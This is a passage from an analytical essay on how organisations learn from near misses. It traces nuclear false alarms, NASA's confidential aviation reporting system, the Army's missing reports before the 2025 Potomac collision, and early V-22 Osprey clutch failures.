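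Sagan also worried about coincidences, such as a computer fault during a real Soviet missile test. Of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater listed, two came from bad data and two from real objects, including a Soviet missile that briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. If each alarm lasted ten minutes and the alarms came at random over the eighteen months, the chance that a false one would overlap a real one was about one in 10,000. That is reassuring for an ordinary year, but in a crisis the events are no longer independent, because both sides move forces and run hurried tests, as the Americans did in October 1962.

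A better test of learning is whether the same mistake recurs. A test tape caused a false warning in 1962, and test software caused another in 1979. Also in 1962, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear he had mistaken for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field, Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone had to drive out to stop them. During the 1973 alert, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a Michigan base set off the whole alarm system, and bomber crews started their engines. There was some learning too, as NORAD launched ten fighters during the November 1979 false warning but none during another the following June.

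Sagan's critics can fairly object that he searched for failures in archives that overrepresent them. Thousands of uneventful shifts left few records, and he chose periods when the forces were under unusual strain. His cases therefore cannot establish how often things went wrong, but they can show that particular safeguards failed in particular ways, however many shifts were uneventful.

The archives also omit some failures. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, although its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the false alert of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Even then, Pentagon reviewers had blacked out much of the memo to President Carter that disclosed it (Unredacted, *False warning of a nuclear missile attack on the United States*, 2012).

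## How civil aviation made confidential reporting work

By 1980, when NORAD was only starting to record its own computers' false data, American civil aviation had been collecting people's accounts of their own mistakes for four years. The scheme began because of the crash of TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, on 1 December 1974. Crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington's National Airport, so the plane headed for Dulles instead. It flew into a Virginia hillside about 25 nautical miles short of the airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier but had missed the hill.

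### A warning that stopped at one airline

Both crews had misunderstood the wording of an approach clearance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil crashes, traced the error in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). A controller cleared Flight 514 for the approach when it was 44 miles from the airport. The captain thought this allowed an immediate descent to 1,800 feet. The controller expected the crew to keep to the higher altitudes on their chart until they had passed a point called Round Hill. The chart contributed to the mistake because its side view left out Round Hill and showed only the 1,800-foot altitude. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the overhead view but decided it applied only to a different route. The aircraft hit the slope at about 1,670 feet.

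The United captain had read the chart the same way in October. After landing, the crew rechecked the chart and realized they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out. They reported the incident through a programme their airline had recently started, which let pilots withhold their names.

United then contacted the Dulles tower of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and also licenses and punishes pilots. United's representative came away believing that controllers would now give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. The airline also tested the chart on several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, and sent every crew a notice about the phrase. It saw no need to recommend any change to the FAA. NASA's *ASRS*, a history of the reporting system that followed, points out that United had no way to share what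 it knew with other airlines.

TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the phrase. But TWA did not know that a United crew had nearly hit a particular hill because of it, even though nothing was classified and United had punished nobody. A general complaint about wording is much easier to put off than a report of a specific near-miss. FAA witnesses testified that they had been unaware of any possible misunderstanding, but the NTSB found that the evidence contradicted them. Other witnesses said that people often withheld reports because they feared punishment, and asked for a system with immunity.

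### Why pilots would not write to the FAA

The FAA set up such a system within five months. Under the terms in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would discipline nobody for a violation if anyone involved reported it within five days. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. This protection was more generous than what pilots have today. But the reports went to FAA headquarters, on a form with spaces for a name and signature, and a box to tick for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

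Pilots had reasons to doubt the offer. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal article, describes an FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency revoked its promise of immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. Many people who had contributed to the agency's research on near-collisions also believed that it had manipulated or omitted their data.

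Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that NASA runs, said the main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's programme received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun wrote that reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which is impossible from a base of zero, so one of these accounts is inexact. By either account, the FAA was receiving very few reports.

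NASA could not fine or ground anybody, and its researchers at the Ames centre in California wanted first-hand accounts of human error. They had started work on a voluntary reporting system modelled on a military one. In August 1975 NASA and the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports and the FAA would pay for the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to Charles Billings, one of its founders. NASA sent 130 alerts about possible hazards and got 108 replies. In 70 of those cases, somebody was already acting on the problem.

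### One report's path

In an early report, a pilot described approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night, navigating by sight. A controller cleared the flight down to 3,500 feet and gave it a heading. The pilot, worried about the mountains, asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA's staff found that this was the second such report from Las Vegas and told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

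A pilot with a similar story today fills in a form, on paper or online, with a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Under the current rules, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB. These reports include the reporter's name, and the FAA gets copies. NASA doesn't give the FAA names from any other report.

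At least two analysts then read the report, and one can telephone the reporter if something is unclear. In the late 1970s analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. Reynard, the system's director in the 1990s, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that analysts are not allowed to check the story with anyone else. This protects the reporter, but it means NASA passes on stories it has not verified.

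NASA then de-identifies the report. It stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the only proof of having filed. Analysts delete the names of people and companies, and the airport often appears as "ZZZ" in the public version. According to the FAA, nobody's identity has leaked since NASA began running the system.

If the hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever could fix it, but does not investigate or recommend a remedy. For instance, pilots complained that they were being dazzled by mirrors at a solar power plant the FAA had approved in the California desert. After NASA's alert, the complaints also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

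Finally, analysts code the report for the database, recording what caused the event and what kept it from becoming an accident. According to AOPA, about 7% of reports reach the public database. The staff of 28, some of them part-time, had 94,302 reports to process in 2017.

The volume of reports has since grown. NASA has received over 2.3 million in total and usually receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received fewer than usual, 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of them, private and business pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or one for every 246 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first three months of 1976. The early reports may have described hazards that were easy to fix, or many reports may now repeat what NASA already knows.

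### What the immunity covers

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" stops the FAA from using the report, or anything learned from it, to punish anyone. It has been a federal regulation since 1979, with exceptions only for crimes and accidents. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty even when the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar.

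The second kind has narrower terms. The FAA will impose no fine and suspend no licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove having sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

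The FAA may still record the violation. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent is also stricter than it sounds. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which a pilot got no waiver because the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, agreed that the conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

These terms came out of a dispute in 1979. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, wanted to end the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He said the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA learned little new from the system.

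His opponents answered that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases by failing to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. NASA's managers also examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The two sides compromised.

| | 1976 to 1979 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved, if one person reports | Only people who report |
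| Deadline | 5 days | 10 days |
| Earlier violations | No effect | None in the past five years |
| FAA's investigation | Stops when it learns of a report | Continues, and may find a violation |
| Who must establish that a report exists | The FAA, by asking NASA | The reporter |

Pilots' groups had predicted that weaker immunity would damage the system. It kept growing instead, which supports Reynard's view that such a system might start without transactional immunity but would need use immunity. Other changes may also have contributed to the growth, since air traffic increased, online forms made filing easier, and airlines began forwarding their own crews' reports. But AOPA reports that about 42% of submissions involve no broken rule, so many people file with no penalty to avoid.

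### Airline programmes and flight recorders

Airlines later built confidential schemes called aviation safety action programmes. The airline, the pilots' union and the FAA usually sign an agreement that gives limited immunity to pilots who report to the company. An airline can learn more about its own routes and training from these reports than from a national database, and can act on them itself. But a company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may suppress what it learns, and other airlines can't learn from a report that stays inside the company, as happened with United in 1974. Most of the programmes therefore share their reports with NASA.

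Airlines also use flight data monitoring, which does not depend on anyone deciding to report. The airline copies the data its aircraft record on every flight and uses software to find moments outside set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground or a landing too far along the runway. At many American airlines, only a pilot whom the union trusts can identify the crew and ask them what happened. Since 2001 an FAA rule has barred the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish crews, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

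Recorded data can reveal events that a crew never noticed. The United pilots realized their mistake, and could report it, only because they looked at the chart again after landing. A modern monitoring programme could have flagged an airliner at 1,800 feet over high ground 25 miles from Dulles even if nobody had reported it. But the recording would not have shown that the captain had trusted the side view of a chart, which the airline needed to know to prevent another such error.

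Since 2007 many American airlines have also sent both kinds of data, without names, to a shared programme sponsored by the FAA and run by MITRE, a non-profit research corporation. Analysts there can see whether several airlines' aircraft are getting ground-proximity warnings on the same approach, even if each airline has had only one or two. An airline can also compare its rate of unstable approaches with everyone else's.

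### What the reports cannot show

Voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because their number also depends on the share of events that people choose to report. According to *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025), from the aviation news service AIN, reports to a shared programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. If crews had reported 60% of events in January and 42% in June, the count would have dropped by that much even if the number of events had stayed the same. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs the programme, acknowledged that lower participation might explain the drop.

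ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* was less cautious the following year. It treated a lack of growth in near-miss reports as a sign that airspace tools were coping with more traffic, and a drop in communication problems as a result of the scrutiny after the January 2025 collision over the Potomac. Both explanations are possible, but a change in what crews choose to report could produce the same counts. Flight data can provide better evidence because the airline knows how many flights it recorded.

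It is harder to show whether near-miss reporting lowers accident rates. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) states as a principle that safety improves when people report hazards and others act on them. The foundation counted 101 airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, 28% fewer than in 2024, but one year's fall doesn't test the principle. NASA accepts that no one can know how many accidents its system has prevented. American airlines have become far safer since 1974, but equipment improved too. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems and began adding altitude warnings to controllers' radar.

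Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied the question more directly in a 2016 article in *Risk Analysis*, using data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident, whether their own or another airline's. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning of serious harm. This fits Dillon and Tinsley's laboratory experiments, and suggests that when the danger in a near miss isn't obvious, somebody has to persuade the airline that it was there.

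The evidence is better for particular hazards. At Las Vegas, two pilots described the same one and the FAA removed it. Reports to NASA also helped show that controllers should give pilots an altitude to maintain when they say "cleared for the approach", an instruction that Flight 514 did not receive.

### What an armed force can copy

American military crews can already file reports with NASA. In its rules, the FAA invites reports from civil pilots, controllers and mechanics, and from "any other person". The Defense Department had a seat on the first advisory body for NASA's reporting system, and military aviation accounted for 11.5% of early reports. In February 2026 NASA counted 672 reports in its "Military/Other" category.

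The immunity protects military crews much less, however. It limits only the FAA, and federal law requires the FAA to refer complaints about service members on duty to their own service. A commander who learns of the error independently can still punish it. Crews are also not allowed to put classified information on the form. They can therefore reasonably report a confusing approach at a shared airport to NASA, but not a fault in a secret radar.

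The independent recipient will be the hardest part for an armed force to copy. The FAA could have another agency, NASA, receive its reports, but a military safety centre usually answers to the same chief as the commanders who punish. A civilian office with security-cleared staff could receive the reports instead, provided that nobody there had any say in discipline or promotion. Pilots, controllers and airlines also advised NASA from the start and vouched for the system to their members. A military service would need people whom junior crews trust to advise the office and vouch for it.

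A military service can grant limited immunity by regulation alone, but it cannot copy the FAA's wording. Neglecting a duty is a crime under American military law, so an exclusion for "criminal offences" could deny immunity for most honest mistakes. The service would have to list the excluded offences, such as sabotage, drunkenness and deliberate disobedience. It would also have to protect people who report near misses, which the American military's safety privilege mostly does not do.

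Classification makes it hard for a military service to publish reports widely, and so do small fleets. Removing the names of the airline and airport hides a Boeing 737 crew among thousands, but if a service keeps twenty aircraft of one type at a single base, everyone there will recognize the incident. The service can still publish what crews report about fatigue, radio calls and maintenance, which seldom needs to be secret, and send the rest to an analyst with a security clearance who sees every unit's reports.

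Showing people that their reports lead to results is the easiest condition to meet. Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw nothing come of it. NASA sends each reporter the stamped strip, a letter of thanks and its monthly safety newsletter. A squadron can tell its crews what it has fixed without revealing who reported the problem.

The US Air Force has copied the airlines' safety action programmes for its transport and tanker crews, but those crews have recently filed fewer reports. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026), from a magazine for these crews, gives totals of 688 reports for fiscal year 2024 and 483 for the first eleven months of fiscal year 2025. The staff projected 543 for the full year by assuming a normal final month of about 60 reports, although crews had been averaging only 44 a month. The decline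 could mean that crews met fewer hazards, flew less or no longer thought reporting was worth the trouble. Flight data from the same aircraft could help the Air Force find out which.

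## The 2025 Potomac collision and the Army's empty record

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a Black Hawk from the US Army's helicopter brigade in Washington collided with an airliner over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The brigade had no crew reports or flight data to warn it of the danger, although civil databases already held thousands of records of helicopters and airliners passing close to each other near Reagan National Airport.

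The Black Hawk was heading south along the river on its pilot's annual evaluation flight with night-vision goggles. It was following Helicopter Route 4, a charted path past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on which helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet. American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita with 64 people aboard, was lined up for the main runway. The controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead, whose approach passed over the helicopter route.

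In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave senators the Board's analysis of what happened next. The controller told the helicopter that a jet was circling to runway 33, but because of poor reception the crew never heard the word "circling". The instructor aboard replied that they had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for watching the other aircraft and keeping clear of it. The controller agreed. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about a second before impact, and the helicopter's crew apparently never saw the danger.

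The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even at 200 feet and close to the east bank, the helicopter would have been only about 75 feet from a jet on the normal glide path.

### Thirteen close passes a day

Early estimates of how often helicopters and airliners came close at the airport conflicted, so the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data. Its chair, Price, presented the results to the Board a year after the crash in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The table combines those results with dates from Homendy's testimony.

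| What the data recorded near the airport | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls between helicopters and airliners in pilots' and controllers' reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | More than 18 a year |
| Cockpit alarms telling a crew to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| Passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
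| Passes within 1,000 feet, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 a month |
| Passes within 500 feet, same routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month |

Most of these passes were probably safe, even though they averaged 390 a month, or about 13 a day. Two aircraft nearly a mile apart are in little danger if one crew is watching the other aircraft, and visual separation was normal practice at this airport. AIN's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to FAA for KDCA* (2025) gives the total as 15,214 over the period, of which 85 were much closer than the rest.

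The 348 passes within 500 feet are harder to explain away. They averaged 5.6 a month, or about 67 a year. (The averages correspond to 62 months of data, so some of the 86 months in the period are presumably missing.) Even if all of the roughly 18 reports a year had concerned passes this close, people would have reported only about a quarter of them. Voluntary reports showed there was a hazard, as they had at Las Vegas in the 1970s, but radar gave a much better idea of its size.

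Price also reported that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. This was perhaps the most useful warning in the data, because the route had at most 75 feet to spare. But before the crash, the FAA had not used that radar data to look for helicopters flying too high.

### Why the Army had nothing on file

An Army pilot who had a close call could file a hazard report or report it through the Army Safety Management Information System, a database with a section for mishaps and near misses. Hazard reports went to a safety officer, who was supposed to fix the problem at the lowest possible level. If the hazard involved the FAA, the Army was also supposed to send the report to the FAA's local office. According to Price, the Army's records contained no mishap, near miss or hazard report for its helicopters near the airport. The brigade's safety manager told investigators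 that its pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the empty record. Investigators found that the brigade and its battalions were generally not punitive, and crews said they were comfortable raising concerns with safety officers and commanders. But crews described paperwork as the safety officer's job, and none mentioned personally entering an event in the database. Even if a pilot talks openly with a safety officer about a close call, analysts at headquarters won't learn of it unless the pilot or the officer writes it down.

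The safety officers had little time to write anything down. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and that manager could spend only half their time on aviation safety. The battalion's safety officer, who was also a pilot, spent about a quarter of their safety work on aviation and the rest on ground safety and occupational health. An airline typically has several people working full-time on flight safety.

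The pilots did not say why they filed so few reports. Homendy's testimony suggests some reasons from research on other pilots, including the effort of filing and doubt that anything will come of it. Many of the close passes may also have seemed unremarkable to the Army crews. Three pilots from the battalion had assumed that staying below the charted altitude kept them clear of airliners, but the route was never designed to provide that separation. Crews routinely asked for visual separation, and one Army instructor admitted sometimes doing so before spotting the other aircraft if it was far away. Each uneventful flight made the habit look safer, much as surviving earlier storms had reassured Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers.

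Even a conscientious pilot could not have reported some of the altitude violations. A Black Hawk's altimeter measures air pressure, and several small errors can add up. The helicopter was nearly 100 feet higher than its instruments read, according to *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (Funk, 2026), an Associated Press report. A crew who believed they were at 180 feet when they were at 278 would have thought they were obeying the rules.

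Flight data monitoring could have caught this, because an analyst comparing many flights would have noticed that helicopters kept exceeding the limit and asked why. The Army did not use it for helicopters. In 2020, a national commission on military aviation safety had recommended using it more widely, and the Army was under orders to adopt it, but an Army safety director said at the NTSB's hearing that nobody had provided the money.

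Helicopter crews were also unaware of the alarms they set off. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system detects a threat, the airliner's pilots get an instruction to climb or descend. If the other aircraft lacks the system, its crew gets no alert and may not know that anything happened. The FAA had no regular process for telling them. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered such alarms, and an Army representative testified that the Army would have found the information valuable too.

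### The FAA's unused warnings

The FAA had more information than the Army and less excuse for missing the danger. In May 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 collision. The airport's controllers then formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers did not explain why the FAA had not adopted it.

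The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that word for places where aircraft might collide on the ground, but it could have marked the danger using a different word. FAA rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce evidence of any for Washington.

Part of the trouble was that the FAA had no fixed definition of a close encounter. One of its computer systems flagged 874 potentially dangerous events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported close calls during the same period. Anyone counting passes within 500 feet would have found several a month.

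Some FAA employees were also afraid to speak, and several talked to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One air traffic safety specialist waited until her retirement was final, then described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices and events that nobody had reported although the rules required it. At the NTSB's public hearing, managers had to sit apart from subordinates because of concern that their presence was influencing the answers. Homendy had everyone there commit not to retaliate against witnesses, but told senators that retaliation happened anyway, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

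Not all controllers were afraid to report problems. Between January 2011 and August 2023, the FAA's confidential programme for controllers received 520 reports related to the airport, about 40 a year, and tower staff said they felt comfortable using it. Frightened specialists may still have withheld other warnings. But the controllers who proposed moving Route 4 had already given the FAA the most important warning, and the FAA did not act on it.

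The NTSB's case summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, begins its list of causes with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on recommendations. It also lists as a cause the Army's failure to teach pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. The contributing factors include the Army's unfinished safety-management system and the lack of data sharing.

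This combination suggests that a just culture is not enough. The Army's crews felt free to speak but filed no reports, while the FAA received reports and proposals from its controllers and changed very little. The FAA might have done no more with a near-miss report from the Army. Still, the Army could have acted without the FAA, for instance by telling its crews to stay off Route 4 while airliners were landing on runway 33.

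### Did secrecy play a part?

Aircraft in busy airspace normally have to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but federal rules exempt military aircraft on sensitive government missions. The Department of Defense considered the Black Hawk's flight sensitive because of its route and landing sites, so the helicopter did not have to broadcast.

The helicopter probably would have broadcast its position if its equipment had worked. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to a setting that should have started the broadcast, even though Army procedures prohibited changing the setting in flight. The broadcast did not start. Funk reports that the system had been faulty for some time, and that the Army later inspected and reconfigured 3,585 helicopters.

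The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the crash. The controller could still see the helicopter on radar, and the airliner had no equipment for receiving such broadcasts. This seems right for that night, but missing broadcasts may have made it harder to learn from earlier close calls. Identifying the helicopter that set off an airliner's alarm can be difficult months later, particularly if the helicopter was not broadcasting. An exemption from broadcasting, meant to hide flights from an enemy, could therefore also prevent an airline's safety staff from finding out which helicopter was involved.

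Any such effect was small compared with the ordinary failures. The FAA's radar recorded the close passes whether or not a helicopter was broadcasting, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone classified the results. Some useful data were still hard to obtain, because the FAA did not share its best proximity measurements widely and airlines treated their own recordings as proprietary. But the Army did not take part in the programme through which airlines pool their data, did not ask the FAA for information and did not routinely use what the FAA published. Its crews could also have submitted reports to NASA's confidential reporting system.

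The case shows how much an armed force can fail to learn even when classification plays almost no part. By the formula in the first section, if crews report none of their close calls, the expected number of reports is zero, however often the Army flies a route and whatever clearance the analyst holds. On 28 January 2025, the day before the collision, the Army's safety files contained no reports of near misses at the airport, so declassifying them would have revealed none.

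### What the Army has changed

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army. In the four Army recommendations on training and equipment, the NTSB recommended that the Army teach crews in Washington how airliners use the airport, put the possible altimeter errors in its manuals, check transponders at least once a year, and verify the accuracy of recorded flight data at least every 18 months.

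The other four recommendations concern learning before an accident. The NTSB asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and to survey its pilots to find out why they do not file reports. It also asked the Army to change how it allocates resources so that it can watch for possible collisions with civil aircraft, and to give flight safety its own staff and budget, separate from occupational health. The survey is sensible because the remedy depends on why pilots don't report. A shorter form would help those who find reporting tedious, but not those who doubt anyone reads the reports.

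The NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA that would also help the Army. The first is to define a close encounter objectively and keep a public database of where they happen. The second is to create a process for promptly telling crews when they have been involved in one. The NTSB also asked the Defense Department's aviation policy board to have the services let crews switch on ADS-B Out in flight.

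In February 2026 an Army spokesperson thanked the investigators and promised to keep working with the NTSB and the FAA. By October, according to Funk, the NTSB had written that it was pleased with the Army's progress on seven of the eight recommendations. Funk does not say which was the exception. Besides fixing transponders, the Army said it had strengthened crew training and was improving how it monitors risks and working with the FAA to share information about close calls. Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports that the FAA has done worse so far.

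The Army finished its own investigation in May 2026 but published the report only on 8 October, with parts blacked out, after months of pressure from the victims' families. The report acknowledged Army failings and recommended checking helicopter operations in other cities. But the lieutenant general who wrote it singled out the two broken radio transmissions, whereas the NTSB put more weight on years of missed warnings. The transmissions did matter, but radio calls are often blocked, and a route on which one lost phrase can kill 67 people was dangerous before that night. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, complained that the report spread responsibility across the Army without establishing who had allowed the risks to persist.

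The larger reform is the Army's version of the safety-management systems that airlines use, which are supposed to find hazards and check that the fixes work. A 2024 directive required the Army to write the new system into its regulations by September 2026 and to comply fully by the end of 2030. Price reported in January that some requirements had been added to policy documents, but that the work had been slowed by shortages of staff and money and by the division of responsibility among many Army organizations. The Army does not appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline, and the changes Funk listed in early October include no new regulations.

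In May 2026, 45 members of Congress asked GAO for an outside review of Army aviation safety, in a letter published by Rep. Beyer's office (2026). They asked, among other things, whether the Army's hazard reports match those of the FAA and other airspace users, and how officials grant and track exemptions from ADS-B Out. Comparing these reports would be a good test, because the NTSB found the Army's empty record only after people had died.

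### Six systems for near misses

Nana and colleagues consulted the specialists of six systems, including the Army's database, for their CNA study, which was published nine months after the collision.

| System | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| Army Safety Management Information System 2.0 | Army Combat Readiness Center |
| Bird-strike and hazard reports | Naval Safety Command |
| Malfunctions of parachuted cargo | Army office for aerial delivery |
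| Navy cranes and lifting equipment | Navy Crane Center |
| Air Force Safety Automated System | Air Force Safety Center |
| Airman Safety Action Program | Aviation Safety Division, Air Force Safety Center |

Some of this separation makes sense. A crane inspector needs to know the load and the state of the cable, which are irrelevant on a form about birds. But separation is a problem when different services face the same hazard. Two minutes before the Potomac collision, the controller was also handling an Air Force helicopter. If its crew had nearly hit an airliner on Route 4, they would have reported it to the Air Force, while an Army crew with the same experience a week later would have reported it to the Army. With only one report each, neither service would have seen a pattern.

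The Air Force collects airmen's own accounts through the Airman Safety Action Program, alongside its main safety database. The Army had no equally direct channel in practice, because pilots left the Army's database to their safety officers. A separate channel does not guarantee reports, but the Air Force's transport and tanker crews were still filing dozens a month even after a recent decline in reporting.

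The Defense Department asked CNA to recommend ways to improve its near-miss systems, how it collects and analyses reports, and how it uses the results, for example by changing training to address the conditions that lead to near misses. CNA compared the information that military and civilian systems record and spoke to 13 specialists from outside the department, in health care, retail, transport and warehousing, food services and construction.

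If all the services asked the same questions about near misses, an analyst could match an Army near miss with an Air Force one. That would not have helped much in Washington, where the Army had no reports to match. The quickest improvement there would have been to give the brigade's safety manager a monthly copy of the FAA's list of passes within 500 feet and enough time to read it.

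## The Osprey's clutch failures before the 2022 crash

The Army had no near-miss reports on file before the Potomac collision. The Marine Corps, by contrast, had known about a clutch fault in its V-22 Osprey for twelve years before the fault first killed anyone. By then, crews had survived it about a dozen times.

The Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its two rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy each fly their own version, and a Joint Program Office run by the Navy manages the design for all three. On 8 June 2022 a Marine Osprey crashed in the California desert during gunnery practice, killing all five people aboard.

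### What a hard clutch engagement does

Each of the Osprey's wingtips carries an engine and a gearbox that turns the rotor. A clutch inside the input quill assembly connects the engine to the gearbox. It lets the rotor keep turning if the engine stops, as a bicycle's back wheel does when the rider stops pedalling. A shaft through the wing joins the two gearboxes, so one engine can drive both rotors in an emergency.

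In a hard clutch engagement, one engine's clutch slips and the other engine takes the whole load through the wing shaft. Then the slipped clutch grips again, and the load jumps back within milliseconds. The aircraft lurches, and the crew has to land at once. After one such event over Arizona in 2017, the Air Force had to replace both engines and five gearboxes. The damage came to more than $5 million, according to *A Mysterious Osprey Clutch Issue Caused the Deaths of 5 Marines* (Toropin and Novelly, 2023).

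That was a serious mishap by cost, but for the people aboard it was a near miss. The jolt can snap the shaft that carries an engine's power to its gearbox, and the engine's computer then shuts the engine down. A crew can survive this if the wing shaft holds. If the wing shaft breaks too, one rotor has power and the other has none. The flight manual warns that a crew cannot recover from this below about 170 knots, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation Into the Class A Aviation Mishap* (2023). Ten of the fifteen events that crews survived happened within three seconds of a vertical takeoff, when an Osprey is flying far slower than that, so those crews needed the wing shaft to hold, however skilled they were.

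In the 2022 California crash, the crew had reported hot gearboxes and was climbing at about 95 knots to cool them when both clutches slipped and re-engaged. The right engine's shaft sheared and the left engine's deformed. The computer shut down the right engine, and the sudden transfer of power broke the wing shaft. The aircraft hit the ground eleven seconds after its last good radar return. The investigators concluded that the pilots could have done nothing to prevent the failure or recover from it.

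### Twelve years of safe landings

The first known clutch failure happened in 2010. *Marine Corps Suspected Part Causing Osprey Clutch Failures in 2010* (Toropin, 2023) describes an internal Marine Corps document showing that the service identified the input quill as the failing part after that event. The programme classed the risk as serious, meaning that it could destroy an aircraft and would probably occur at least once in a million flight hours.

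Until 2023 the main protection against clutch failures was training pilots to respond to them, and the programme updated its simulators and procedures. The Marines and the manufacturer, Bell Boeing, started redesigning the quill in 2017, but the effort failed in 2020. The engineering was difficult because they could not reproduce the failure in a laboratory and so could not observe how it began.

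According to Defense One (2023), the services had counted fifteen clutch failures that crews survived by August 2022, and the programme office later counted the California crash as the sixteenth failure. At least two of the fifteen came after the crash, so no more than thirteen crews had landed safely before it. Thirteen safe landings are weak evidence that the next crew would survive, because even if one failure in ten were fatal, the chance of thirteen survivals in a row would be about 25% (0.9^13).

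The Marine Corps called the crash an "unanticipated" failure when it published the investigation in July 2023. Its internal document went further, stating that the service had not known both clutches could fail together. Yet the flight manual warns that a clutch event on one side can trigger one on the other. The investigators cite the manual's January 2020 edition, so the warning was in print more than two years before the crash, unless it was added to that edition afterward. The Corps had stronger evidence for its claim about the wing shaft. Its investigators searched reports going back to 2000 and found no earlier case of an Osprey losing both an engine and that shaft.

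### Why the Air Force stopped flying and the Marines did not

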